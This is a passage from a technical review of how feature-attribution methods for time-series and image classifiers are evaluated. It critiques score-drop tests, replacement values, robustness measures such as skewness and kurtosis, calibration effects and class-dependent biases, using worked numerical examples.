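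The trade-off remains when a generative model fills the gap. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, but the generative model fills that region with new snow. Because this restores the evidence, the score doesn't fall and the correct attribution fails the test. In another of their examples, two very different attribution maps led to almost the same reconstructed image and therefore the same deletion score.

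They propose making a separate replacement image for each network. An optimisation procedure adjusts the image until the activations just before the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the overall strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average. This image balanced removing information and staying close to the training images better than the standard replacement values did. However, near-zero activations almost guarantee low class scores and also limit the measured distance to the training images, so the image does well on both measures largely because of how it is made. The comparison does not show that feature rankings based on this image are more accurate. Partly replaced images, which make up most of the test, may also behave differently from the full replacement image.

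Subtracting the result for one order from the result for the other doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues tested twelve methods with ten replacement values and found that rankings by this difference, the symmetric relevance gain, still changed with the replacement value. They think the tests by Blücher and colleagues looked more stable because those tests included only values that remove little information.

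### The time-series metrics with other replacement values

Two later studies applied the AUC and F1 metrics of Turbé and colleagues to ordinary classifiers, which had not been trained on noise.

Serramazza and colleagues found that $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ noise gave almost the same area under the curve for every attribution method on their synthetic data. Distribution shift explains this result. As they added noise, all four classifiers ended up predicting the negative class for every series, although half of the test series were positive. If noise makes a classifier predict the negative class for every series, positive series lose nearly all of their predicted probability and negative series lose none, so the average drop is about 0.5 whichever points the tester corrupts first.

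They added five other replacement values: zero, a local mean, a global mean, and Gaussian random draws around each of those means. The local mean is the average over the test series for one signal at one time step, and the global mean is a single average over everything. They then discarded every replacement value for which the best method's area was less than 15% above the area for random relevance, and averaged over the rest.

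On the synthetic data, this rule removed all three kinds of noise and kept zero and the two means. The three remaining replacement values gave almost identical results, with a standard deviation above 0.01 in only one case. But the synthetic signals are waves that oscillate around zero, so their means are presumably also close to zero. The three values may therefore be practically the same, in which case their similar results would be little evidence of robustness.

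The 15% rule is also somewhat circular. If no method beats random relevance, either the replacement value is unsuitable or the attributions are bad, but a tester following the rule always blames the replacement value. The rule therefore tends to make attribution methods look better than random. A tester could avoid this by choosing the replacement values in advance, or by checking how the classifier responds to fully corrupted series, which requires no attributions.

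Computing one relevance for each chunk of the series had the largest effect of any change. Serramazza and colleagues divided each signal into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal chunks and averaged the results. The table gives the areas on the synthetic data.

| Network | Random, points | Random, chunks | Shapley Value Sampling, points | Shapley Value Sampling, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTran | 0.433 | 0.260 | 0.468 | 0.597 |
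| MiniRocket | 0.402 | 0.255 | 0.421 | 0.674 |
| ResNet | 0.321 | 0.172 | 0.466 | 0.625 |
| dResNet | 0.391 | 0.172 | 0.416 | 0.657 |

Shapley Value Sampling was barely better than random for three of the four networks with single points, but far better for all four with chunks. The attributions themselves probably improved, because the method had far fewer values to estimate. For ConvTran, the average precision against the planted signal rose from 0.194 to 0.457, and the computing time fell from hours to about seven minutes.

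In the random columns, corrupting scattered single points lowered the scores much more than corrupting whole chunks. Lost information is an unlikely explanation, because a wave with scattered gaps is still easy to recognise from the remaining points, whereas a missing chunk can remove the wave completely. The jagged shape of the damaged series seems a more likely cause. However, the averages in the two columns may have been taken over different sets of replacement values. On two datasets of people exercising, the areas for random points and random chunks were also fairly similar in seven of eight cases.

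One of those datasets, which tracks people doing a military press, shows that passing the 15% rule does not guarantee a stable ranking. The rule excluded only the global Gaussian, and the lead over random relevance was well above 15%. Yet the best method often changed with the replacement value, and for ConvTran, three values gave three different best methods. Serramazza and colleagues average over the values to reduce the problem, which they describe as still open. Averaging gives a single ranking but hides the disagreement between values.

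In the second study, Papadeas and colleagues used four replacement values: $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ noise, the global Gaussian, the local mean, and the global mean. They also varied the reference input from which the Shapley-value method computes its attributions, using either all zeros or the average training series. These choices made little difference for most combinations of dataset and classifier, but in the exceptions the differences were large enough to reverse conclusions.

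For a ResNet that classified stars by their brightness over time, the zero reference had the higher F1 when points were replaced with the global mean, and the average reference had the higher F1 when they were replaced with the local mean. With either kind of noise, the two references scored nearly the same. For MiniRocket on the military press data, the zero reference did better with $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ noise and the global mean, and the average reference did better with the other kind of noise and the local mean. Since both the attribution and the test compare the input with a substitute, a method may score well partly because the two substitutes suit each other.

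The nearly flat curves came from MiniRocket on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements with 150 time steps per series. With attributions based on the average reference, accuracy fell slightly and then rose as the corruption increased. The probability of the predicted class hardly changed, so the area was close to zero. With the zero reference, accuracy fell to chance level.

Judged by the area alone, the attributions based on the average reference are nearly worthless, but AUC Difference, which replaces points with values from a typical series of another class, ranked them above those based on the zero reference. The two tests also treat negative relevance differently, so the replacement value may not be the only cause of the conflict. A flat curve could mean that the attribution missed the important points, that it marked too few points as positive, or that the replacement values left intact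 the evidence the model uses.

Papadeas and colleagues suspect that these results are inconsistent because the models were not trained with noise. In their preliminary experiments, such training made classifiers other than deep neural networks less accurate, so they suggest that the metrics may be suitable only for neural networks that can be trained this way without losing accuracy. Neither study trained the same network with and without noise and compared the rankings, which would most directly show how much of the problem the training solves.

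## The spread across samples behind a single average

The scores in the previous sections are averages over a whole test set, and a fairly high average can combine complete successes with complete failures. When Wei and colleagues corrupted the top 15% of the positively relevant points according to DeepLiftShap in their four-signal version of the synthetic data, the normalised score drop averaged 0.66. Of the four test samples (individual series) they plotted separately, two had large drops and two had almost none. The 0.66 must be an average over more than these four samples, because two drops of at most 1 and two close to 0 can't average much more than 0.5.

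The rankings also differed. In the two samples with large drops, the top-ranked points clustered on the fast wave that carries the class information, but in the other two they were scattered over the whole series. Wei and colleagues conclude that DeepLiftShap seems to have missed the relevant points in those two samples. They are probably right, since the scattered points and the small drops both suggest it. But a sample's distance from the decision boundary also affects its drop, so they added a calibration experiment.

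The variation matters most to people who use attributions one at a time. Wei and colleagues imagine a clinician who receives a model's diagnosis for one patient's electrocardiogram and asks which parts of the recording the model used. The clinician cannot tell from a good average over all patients whether this patient's attribution map is good.

### What the tester averages, and in what order

Wei and colleagues average the curves, then compute a single area. Image researchers often do the reverse. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) computes an area for each image and then averages the areas over the test set. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also starts with separate insertion and deletion curves for each of 1,000 images.

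Both orders give the same result if the tester measures every sample at the same points on the horizontal axis. For $L$ samples with score-drop curves $\tilde{S}_n$,

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\tilde{S}_n(\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\int_0^1 \tilde{S}_n(\phi)\,d\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the corrupted share of the input. Image tests usually meet this condition, because they change the same number of pixels in every image at each step.

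In the time-series test, the share of a sample that is corrupted at a given $k$ differs between samples, because $k$ is a share of the positively relevant points and their number varies. Wei and colleagues average both the drop and the corrupted share at each $k$. Suppose a method marks 20% of one sample as positive and 80% of another, and the drop rises linearly to 1.0 for the first sample and to 0.2 for the second.

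| | First sample | Second sample | Mean of the two areas | Area under the averaged curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the extension to the right edge | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Without the extension | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Averaging the curves before computing the result lowers it in one case and raises it in the other. Both effects would reverse if the sample with more marked points had the larger drop.

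Averaging before computing F1 can give a different result from averaging afterward, even when all samples share the same axis. Take one sample with a top-first area of 0.9 and a bottom-first area of 0.1, and another where both areas are 0.1. Their F1 scores are 0.45 and 0.09, which average 0.27. The averaged areas are 0.5 and 0.1, which give an F1 of 0.32. As long as the top-first areas are positive, the F1 of the averages is at least as high as the average F1, because a harmonic mean is a concave function. Wei and colleagues compute F1 from the averaged curves, so they penalize uneven results less than they would if they scored each sample separately.

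Computing the area for each sample first also leaves one number per sample, so the tester can examine the spread without running the model again.

### Two test sets with the same mean

Suppose two test sets both have a mean drop of 0.66. In the first, every drop is close to 0.66, so a user can expect any map to point to inputs that account for about two thirds of the predicted probability. In the second, 66% of the drops are 1 and 34% are 0, so about one map in three fails completely, and the mean does not show which ones. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, since it is close to zero in the first and 0.47 in the second.

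Wei and colleagues call a method robust if, in all or at least most samples, it finds the points the model used. In earlier work, robustness usually means that an explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly. *SAFARI* (2023), for example, measures the worst discrepancy between explanations within a small neighbourhood of an input, and the share of that neighbourhood in which the explanation is misleading.

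Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested a related property, which they call consistency. They placed the same stretch of data at the top, middle or bottom of a larger frame filled with random noise and compared the relevance rankings of its points across the three positions. On a dataset of power demand, the average Kendall correlation between the rankings from Integrated Gradients was 0.85 for an LSTM, 0.06 for a convolutional network and 0.03 for a Transformer. Balestra and colleagues use "robustness" only for whether the relevance of signals moves with them when a tester swaps two signals.

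A method can be stable in these senses and still be unfaithful. One that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable, but corrupting its top-ranked points would rarely cause large drops. A faithful method can also be unstable if a small change makes the model rely on different parts of the input. Wei and colleagues similarly object that stability tests risk assuming the model behaves the same way on the original and altered inputs. Their own approach avoids that assumption, but it depends on the score drop, so it has the same problems with replacement values and unfamiliar inputs.

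### Ridge-line plots

To show the spread, Wei and colleagues estimate the distribution of the drops over all test samples at each $k$ from 5% to 95%, in steps of ten percentage points. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each sample's drop and adds up the bumps. The ten curves, stacked vertically, form a ridge-line plot. For a good method, the peak should move close to 1 at a low $k$, with only a thin tail on the left.

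They describe four common shapes:

- Shape A has a sharp peak at large drops and a thin left tail, so the method works for most samples.
- Shape B is roughly symmetric and indicates that the method finds little relevant information in most samples.
- Shape C resembles A, but more samples have only middling drops.
- Shape D has two peaks, because the method succeeds on some samples and fails on others.

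The plots are useful, particularly for showing shape D, which can't be seen in an average. But some of the spread is unrelated to the quality of the rankings. At the same $k$, a sample with more positively relevant points receives more noise and may have a larger drop for that reason alone. A tester could correct for this by reading each sample's curve at a fixed share of all points.

Smoothing with wide bumps can also merge two nearby peaks, and bumps centred on a drop of 1 extend above 1, the largest possible drop. A histogram, such as the one in *VARSHAP* (2025) for a correlation-based faithfulness score, looks rougher but does not extend past that limit.

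### Skewness and kurtosis

Wei and colleagues reduce each distribution to two numbers, skewness and excess kurtosis. Let $\tilde{S}_n$ now be the drop of sample $n$ at a given $k$ in top-first order, and $\tilde{S}_m$ the mean drop over all $L$ samples. Then

$$\kappa_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left(\tilde{S}_n - \tilde{S}_m\right)^i, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{kurt} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2} - 3.$$

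Skewness measures asymmetry. It is negative when the long tail is on the left, which here means that a minority of samples have much smaller drops than the rest. Kurtosis raises the deviations to the fourth power, so it depends mostly on the samples furthest from the mean. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, which makes it zero for a normal distribution. Wei and colleagues interpret more negative skewness and higher kurtosis as signs of robustness. Their example of shape A has a skewness of −6.00 and an excess kurtosis of 36.75.

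They then rescale both quantities to lie between 0 and 1, plot them against $k$ and compute the areas:

$$\overline{AUC\,Skew} = 1 - \int_{0.05}^{1}\text{skew}\;dk, \qquad AUC\,Kurt = \int_{0.05}^{1}\text{kurt}\;dk.$$

Higher is better for both. To compare methods, they rescale these areas again from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, as they do with the top-first area and F1.

The horizontal axis here is $k$, the share of the positively relevant points, whereas the original area uses the share of all points. This again favors methods that mark more points, because their drops tend to approach 1 at a lower $k$.

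### Results on synthetic data, noisy data and public datasets

The first test used a Transformer with 92% accuracy on 1,500 synthetic test samples, and Wei and colleagues repeated it five times. DeepLiftShap came first on all four scores. Shapley Value Sampling and DeepLift were close behind by area and F1 but well behind on the two new scores. In the ridge-line plots, the drops peaked near 1 for all three methods, but the distributions for Shapley Value Sampling and DeepLift began to skew toward 1 only at a higher $k$, which explains their lower results on the new scores. KernelShap had small drops for almost all samples.

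The new scores separated methods whose averages were similar. DeepLiftShap may be more reliable from sample to sample, or it may mark more points as positive, so that each level of $k$ corrupts more of the series. Plotting the same distributions against the share of all points corrupted would help to distinguish these explanations.

For the second test, they added Gaussian noise to the synthetic data at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 decibels, so the signal had about 100, 32 and 10 times the power of the noise. They trained new networks on each version with the same settings as before. The table gives the rescaled scores, averaged over the clean version and the three noisy ones.

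| Network | Score | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | DeepLiftShap | GradShap | KernelShap | Shapley Value Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Top-first area | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| | AUC Skew | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| | AUC Kurt | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Bi-LSTM | Top-first area | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
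| | AUC Skew | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | AUC Kurt | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Transformer | Top-first area | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| | AUC Skew | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| | AUC Kurt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Shapley Value Sampling is the most robust method on noisy data. It has the highest area and the highest AUC Skew for all three networks. DeepLiftShap led for the Transformer on clean data, but its AUC Skew for that network averages 0.72 across the four versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so it evidently did not keep its lead on all the noisy versions.

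The third test covered 20 public datasets, 19 from a standard archive of time-series problems plus the electrocardiograms. The datasets have 361 to 16,637 series, 8 to 1,024 time steps, 1 to 30 signals and 2 to 10 classes. On both average performance and robustness, DeepLiftShap did best for the CNN, and Shapley Value Sampling for the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer. KernelShap came last on average performance for every dataset and network.

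For the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer, the scores of the other four methods varied widely between datasets. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that the methods find the important information in some datasets and miss it in others. If the plotted scores are relative to the six methods, like those in the table, a low score means only that a method did worse than its competitors on that dataset. Some of the datasets also suit the test poorly. A series in PenDigits, a collection of handwritten digits, has two signals of eight time steps each. Even if all 16 points had positive relevance, the lowest corruption level, 5% of those points, would be less than one point.

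### What skewness and kurtosis miss

The AUC Skew rows in the table are nearly copies of the area rows. For the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer, the two scores put all six methods in the same order. For the CNN, they differ only in the order of three methods whose scores are almost equal. Wei and colleagues observe that robustness is generally linked to average performance, and they treat this as a finding about attribution methods. Much of the link may be arithmetic. If each drop is either 0 or 1 and their mean is $m$, then

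$$\text{skew} = \frac{1-2m}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}.$$

Skewness then depends only on the mean, so it adds no information. Real drops also take values in between, but the upper limit of 1 has a similar effect. When most drops are close to 1, the long tail can only be on the left.

When a distribution is strongly skewed, kurtosis adds little information beyond the skewness. *Lottery Spending*, a statistical analysis of gambling surveys, notes that kurtosis is always at least the squared skewness plus 1. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so with a skewness of −6.00 it must be at least 34. The example of shape A has an excess kurtosis of 36.75.

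Five invented test sets show what the two measures respond to. The last two columns contain simpler summaries for comparison.

| Drops in the test set | Mean | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | 10th percentile | Share below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal around 0.66, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 66% at 1, 34% at 0 | 0.66 | −0.68 | −1.54 | 0 | 34% |
| 95% at 1, 5% at 0 | 0.95 | −4.13 | 15.05 | 1 | 5% |
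| 5% at 1, 95% at 0 | 0.05 | 4.13 | 15.05 | 0 | 95% |
| 95% at 0.10, 5% at 0.05 | 0.10 | −4.13 | 15.05 | 0.10 | 100% |

The first two rows are the two test sets with a mean of 0.66. By skewness, the set with 34% complete failures looks more robust than the set where every map does about equally well. Kurtosis gives the opposite order, which is the sensible one. If the samples were perfectly consistent, all with exactly the same drop, both measures would be undefined because their formulas would divide by zero.

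A method that succeeds on 95% of the samples and one that fails on 95% have the same kurtosis, and only the sign of the skewness distinguishes them, so a poor method can have high kurtosis. In the noise experiment, KernelShap is the worst method by area for all three networks, but it has the highest AUC Kurt scores for the CNN (0.97) and the Bi-LSTM (0.99). Wei and colleagues explain that its drops form a sharp peak around zero. They advise checking average performance first and looking at robustness only if the average is satisfactory, which would exclude KernelShap.

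The last row of the invented examples shows why skewness can't replace this first check. No sample in that row has a drop above 0.10, yet the skewness and kurtosis match those of the method that succeeds on 95% of the samples. Neither measure depends on a distribution's location or width. Wei and colleagues write that higher kurtosis means less spread, but *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application to Identification* shows that distributions with the same kurtosis can have different variances.

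Kurtosis is also most sensitive to the rarest failures. If a method fails completely on five of 1,500 samples and succeeds completely on the rest, the excess kurtosis is 295, and with only one failure it is 1,495. Cutting the failures from 34% to 17% of the samples would matter far more to users, but it raises the excess kurtosis only from −1.54 to 1.09. The large standard deviations in the noise experiment are consistent with this sensitivity. For the Transformer, the AUC Kurt scores are 0.64 ± 0.30 for Shapley Value Sampling, 0.57 ± 0.40 for KernelShap and 0.56 ± 0.42 for DeepLiftShap, so they don't establish a ranking of the three methods.

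Rescaling makes the scores harder to interpret because each one depends on which other methods the tester included. If four methods have raw values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 1. Without the fourth method, the other three score 0, 0.5 and 1. In the noise experiment, KernelShap's high kurtosis similarly pushes the other methods' scores towards zero. A rescaled score of 1 means only that a method did better than the other five, not that it is robust.

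### Plainer ways to report the spread

The share of samples whose drop is below a chosen threshold is a more direct answer to the user's question. In the table of invented test sets, the share below 0.3 is different in all five cases, and it is easy to understand. It is also easy to estimate, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for 1,500 samples and a true failure rate of 34%.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the tester should choose it before seeing the results. For a two-class classifier, a natural choice is the drop at which the prediction changes, $1 - 0.5/S(X)$, which is 0.47 for an original probability of 0.95. The tester would then report the share of samples for which corrupting the top-ranked points does not change the prediction. Like accuracy, this share discards the size of the drop.

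It is also possible to show every threshold at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends such curves, called performance profiles, for comparing algorithms whose results vary between tasks and training runs. The same idea works for score drops. For each threshold $\tau$, the profile gives the share of samples whose drop is larger:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of samples with } \tilde{S}_n > \tau}{L}.$$

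For the test set whose drops are all close to 0.66, the profile stays at 1 until the threshold nears 0.66 and then falls quickly to 0. For the test set of complete successes and failures, it is level at 0.66 from 0 to 1. The area under both profiles is 0.66, because the area under a profile equals the mean drop if no drop is negative. A profile therefore gives the usual average and also shows how the drops are spread, and it doesn't require choosing a smoothing width. Confidence bands, which the 2021 paper draws by resampling the data, would also show how much of a difference between two methods might be due to chance.

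Quantiles are a more compact alternative, but the choice of quantile matters. The 10th percentile is 1 for the method that fails on 5% of the samples, so it misses those failures, while the 2nd percentile would be 0. The median is a poor choice when most drops are near 0 or 1, because it jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the share of successes passes one half. In 2,000 simulated runs with samples of 10 to 50 values, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) similarly found that central quantiles were harder to estimate when the values concentrated away from the centre.

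Some summaries that work well elsewhere would hide the problem here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few extreme values can't dominate. If an attribution method fails completely on 20% of the samples and succeeds completely on the others, its interquartile mean is a perfect 1, because the failures, which a clinician would most want to know about, all fall in the discarded lowest quarter.

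None of these summaries shows what the failures look like. For images, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) sorts the attributions by score, groups them into percentile bins and displays a combined map for each bin. Wei and colleagues do something similar with just four series, where the scattered points may help explain why the drops were small. The summaries also describe one method at a time, so they don't show whether two methods fail on the same samples.

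### Judging a single explanation

The clinician's question is about one patient, so the tester can answer it more directly by corrupting the top-ranked points in that patient's recording. A very small drop in the score would be a reason to distrust the map, however good the method is on average. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) also judges explanations individually, so that a system can withhold the poor ones. It measures faithfulness and stability, among other qualities, and defines stability as the average similarity between ten explanations of the same prediction. For methods that use random sampling, such as KernelShap, comparing repeated explanations could identify unreliable maps without corrupting the input.

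A single drop is hard to interpret without knowing what other rankings would achieve on the same input. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) illustrate this with two inputs whose explanations get the same score on a pixel-flipping test. That score is better than most possible rankings would get on one input, but only average on the other. They propose subtracting the score of the reversed ranking. The sign of the difference then shows whether a ranking is better or worse than average for that input, as it does with the degradation score.

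Subtracting the score of the reversed ranking was tested on two small datasets where every possible ranking could be scored, 3,628,800 for inputs with ten features and 362,880 for inputs with nine. With five inputs from the first dataset, the subtraction kept 85% of all pairs of rankings in their original order. Subtracting the average score of random rankings instead took more than six random rankings to do as well. The reversed ranking therefore provides a reference for a single input with only one more run of the test. But if corruption barely affects the model's output for that input, the difference is close to zero for every ranking, good or bad.

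## Small drops caused by the class or the model's confidence

A sample may keep its score under corruption because the attribution missed the important points, or because its score is hard to change. Wei and colleagues tested one reason for the latter, the sample's distance from the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches to another class. Later studies found that the class can also matter.

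### Distance from the decision boundary

In a two-class model, the predicted class's lead is its raw score minus the other class's. Corruption that removes the same amount of evidence from two samples can cause very different drops, because probabilities near 1 barely change when the lead shrinks. Lowering the lead by 4 causes a relative drop in probability of only 0.02 in a sample with a lead of 8, but 0.86 in a sample with a lead of 2.

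Wei and colleagues examined this effect by calibrating their Transformer. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often it is right, so it is correct on 75% of the predictions to which it gives 0.75. They wanted the model to be less confident near the boundary, which in the synthetic data lies where the two fast frequencies add up to 60. The sum ranges from 20 to 100, and class 1 has the higher sums. They rescaled the sum to $f = (\text{sum} - 20)/80$ and added a term to the training loss:

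$$\text{Loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + (p_1 - f)^2, \text{ averaged over samples.}$$

$p_1$ is the probability of class 1, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. When the sum is 40, $f = 0.25$, so the target probability for the correct class, class 0, is 0.75. Another version was trained with the extra term on class 0, using $1-f$ as the target.

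The distributions of score drops in the ridge-line plots became more sharply peaked and more skewed towards large drops. Wei and colleagues report that the comparison between the six attribution methods did not change, and conclude that their evaluation ranks methods effectively "regardless of sample sensitivity to corruption".

The experiment gives limited support for this conclusion because it covers only one architecture and one synthetic dataset, and the evidence is a set of plots without scores for the calibrated model. The two versions are also not independent checks, since $p_0 = 1 - p_1$ with two classes. Both versions therefore have the same loss and differ only in the randomness of training.

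The extra term may also have had less effect than intended. For the sample with a sum of 40, predicting the target of 0.75 gives a cross-entropy of 0.288 and an extra term of zero, while predicting 1 gives a cross-entropy of zero and an extra term of only 0.0625. The printed loss is therefore lowest at full confidence for this and every other sample in the dataset. The term does weaken the push towards full confidence near the boundary, so it could still have changed the model, but the plots do not show the resulting probabilities.

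Confidence can't change the ranking of methods on a single sample at a single level of corruption, because a larger fall in the lead always means a larger fall in probability, but it can change the ranking of their averages. Suppose method A lowers the lead by 4 on both samples from the earlier example, while method B lowers it by 2 on the near sample and by 7.5 on the far one. The second row of the table shows the result of dividing all raw scores by 4, which makes the model less confident but doesn't change any predicted class.

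| Raw scores | A, near | A, far | A, mean | B, near | B, far | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Divided by 4 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Method A has the higher average with the original scores, but method B has the higher average with the divided scores. So even if dividing the scores leaves the ranking of methods unchanged on one dataset, it may change the ranking on another.

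Temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a model, divides its raw scores by a constant. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested whether a constant chosen on intact images also works on corrupted ones. With pixels replaced by zeros, it reduced the largest calibration error over all corruption levels from 0.418 to 0.181 for a ResNet50 but raised it from 0.262 to 0.306 for a vision transformer. Choosing a separate constant for each range of corruption levels brought both errors below 0.02. A score-drop test also uses the probabilities after corruption, so calibrating the model on intact inputs alone is not enough. Because the error varied with the amount of corruption, it can distort the shape of a score-drop curve as well as its height.

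### When corrupted inputs default to one class

Some models assign corrupted inputs to one class by default, as the classifiers of Serramazza and colleagues did with noise. If the default is class 0, corrupting a class 0 sample does not lower the predicted probability of its class, however good the attribution is, but that probability drops easily for a class 1 sample.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, the shift towards "healthy" persisted even when they left the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, intact. In a score-drop test, almost any ranking would lower the score of a scan with a tumour, but almost none would lower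 the score of a healthy scan.

They measure the shift by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random corruption:

$$D = \sum_c q'_c \ln\frac{q'_c}{q_c},$$

where $q_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$ and $q'_c$ is the share after corruption. The result is 0 if the shares stay the same. If they move from 50:50 to 90:10, it is 0.37. The measure needs no attributions, so a tester could use it to check a replacement value before scoring any method.

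Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the network unchanged. They apply a linear formula to its raw scores, fitted so that predictions on corrupted inputs match those on the intact ones. This reduced the shift on images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did. However, they fit the formula on randomly corrupted inputs, so it may not suit corruption aimed at the top-ranked points.

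### Class differences on four public datasets

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* examines how common such differences are in time series. The researchers trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series problems. FordA and FordB are related fault-detection tasks with two classes of about equal size. Wafer is an anomaly-detection task with classes of very unequal size, and ElectricDevices has seven classes.

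They compared five attribution methods:

- Integrated Gradients
- GradShap
- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input
- feature occlusion, which changes parts of the input and records the effect on the output.

For 300 test samples per class, they corrupted up to half of each series in steps of 2%, in both orders, and computed the degradation score. They used six replacement strategies: zero, a local average, two kinds of random noise, the value with its sign flipped, and the series maximum minus the value. They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2.

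On FordB, with InceptionTime as the model and inputs corrupted by the local average, Integrated Gradients, GradShap and occlusion had high scores on many class 1 samples, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad had mostly negative scores. On class 0, the scores of all five methods were centred near zero, and those of the first three clustered tightly around it. Class 0 therefore hardly separated good methods from bad ones, which suggests that the main problem was the model's response to corruption. For occlusion, the class 0 scores stayed near zero with all six named corruption strategies.

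A degradation score near zero can mean that neither order of corruption lowers the probability or that both orders destroy it. The first explanation is more likely here, because corruption that destroyed every class 0 prediction would push series towards class 1, and class 1 series would then lose almost no score.

Class effects could also explain ridge-line plots with two peaks, because each peak could come from a different class. Plotting the classes separately would test this.

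### The class-adjusted degradation score

To penalise such differences, the researchers subtract a term from the average degradation score $\overline{DS}$. For two classes with mean scores $\overline{DS}_0$ and $\overline{DS}_1$,

$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\right|,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. They use $\alpha = 1$. If the class means are 1 and 0 and the classes are equally large, the average is 0.5, which looks moderately good. The penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

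With $\alpha = 1$ and two classes of equal size, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class means, so we can work out both means from the published averages. The table gives them for InceptionTime and occlusion.

| Dataset | Replacement | Average | Adjusted | Implied class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 and −0.001 |
| FordB | zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 and 0.015 |
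| Wafer | zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 and 0.016 |
| Wafer | Gaussian noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 and −0.419 |

The FordA average of 0.205 comes entirely from one class. On Wafer, corrupting the inputs with noise instead of zeros changes the average from clearly positive to clearly negative, although the attributions are the same.

On the two Ford datasets, no replacement value made both classes respond well. The highest adjusted score for any network, method and replacement was 0.010 on FordA and 0.039 on FordB, both from replacing inputs with a constant of 0.5.

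With more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs of classes, which can hide a single failing class. If six of seven equally large classes have a mean of 1 and the seventh has a mean of 0, the average is 0.86 and the adjusted score is still 0.71. The researchers warn that the penalty may understate class effects on ElectricDevices.

The plain average also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. With the same class means of 1 and 0, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if 90% of the samples belong to the class with a mean of 1, even though the explanations are unchanged. With the opposite mix, it falls to 0.1. The penalty stays at 0.5, so the adjusted scores are 0.4 and −0.4. A reader would take the negative score to mean that the method reverses the order of importance, but it does so for neither class.

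This matters for Wafer, whose full test set has a class ratio of about 11:89. Given the table's class means for zero replacement, the average over the full set would be 0.48 if the larger class is the one that responds, and 0.07 if it is the smaller one. The area under the score-drop curve is also an average over samples, so it depends on the class mix too. Weighting the class means equally removes this dependence, and reporting them separately also shows how the classes differ.

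### Whether the penalty blames the attribution for the model's behaviour

If a model assigns corrupted inputs to class 0, even a perfect attribution gets a score of about 0 on class 0 and therefore an adjusted score of about 0. The penalty then lowers the attribution's score for something the model does. On FordA, with InceptionTime and zero replacement, it also removes nearly all the differences between four of the five methods:

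| Method | Average | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| GradShap | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Plain gradient | −0.096 | −0.197 |

The four methods with positive averages are nearly tied after adjustment, although they differ widely on the class that responds to corruption. The researchers suspect that the classifier's learned biases cause the class effects. If so, a large penalty is better evidence against the replacement value, or the test as a whole, than against the attribution method. It would make more sense to compare methods on the responding class and treat the other class as untested.

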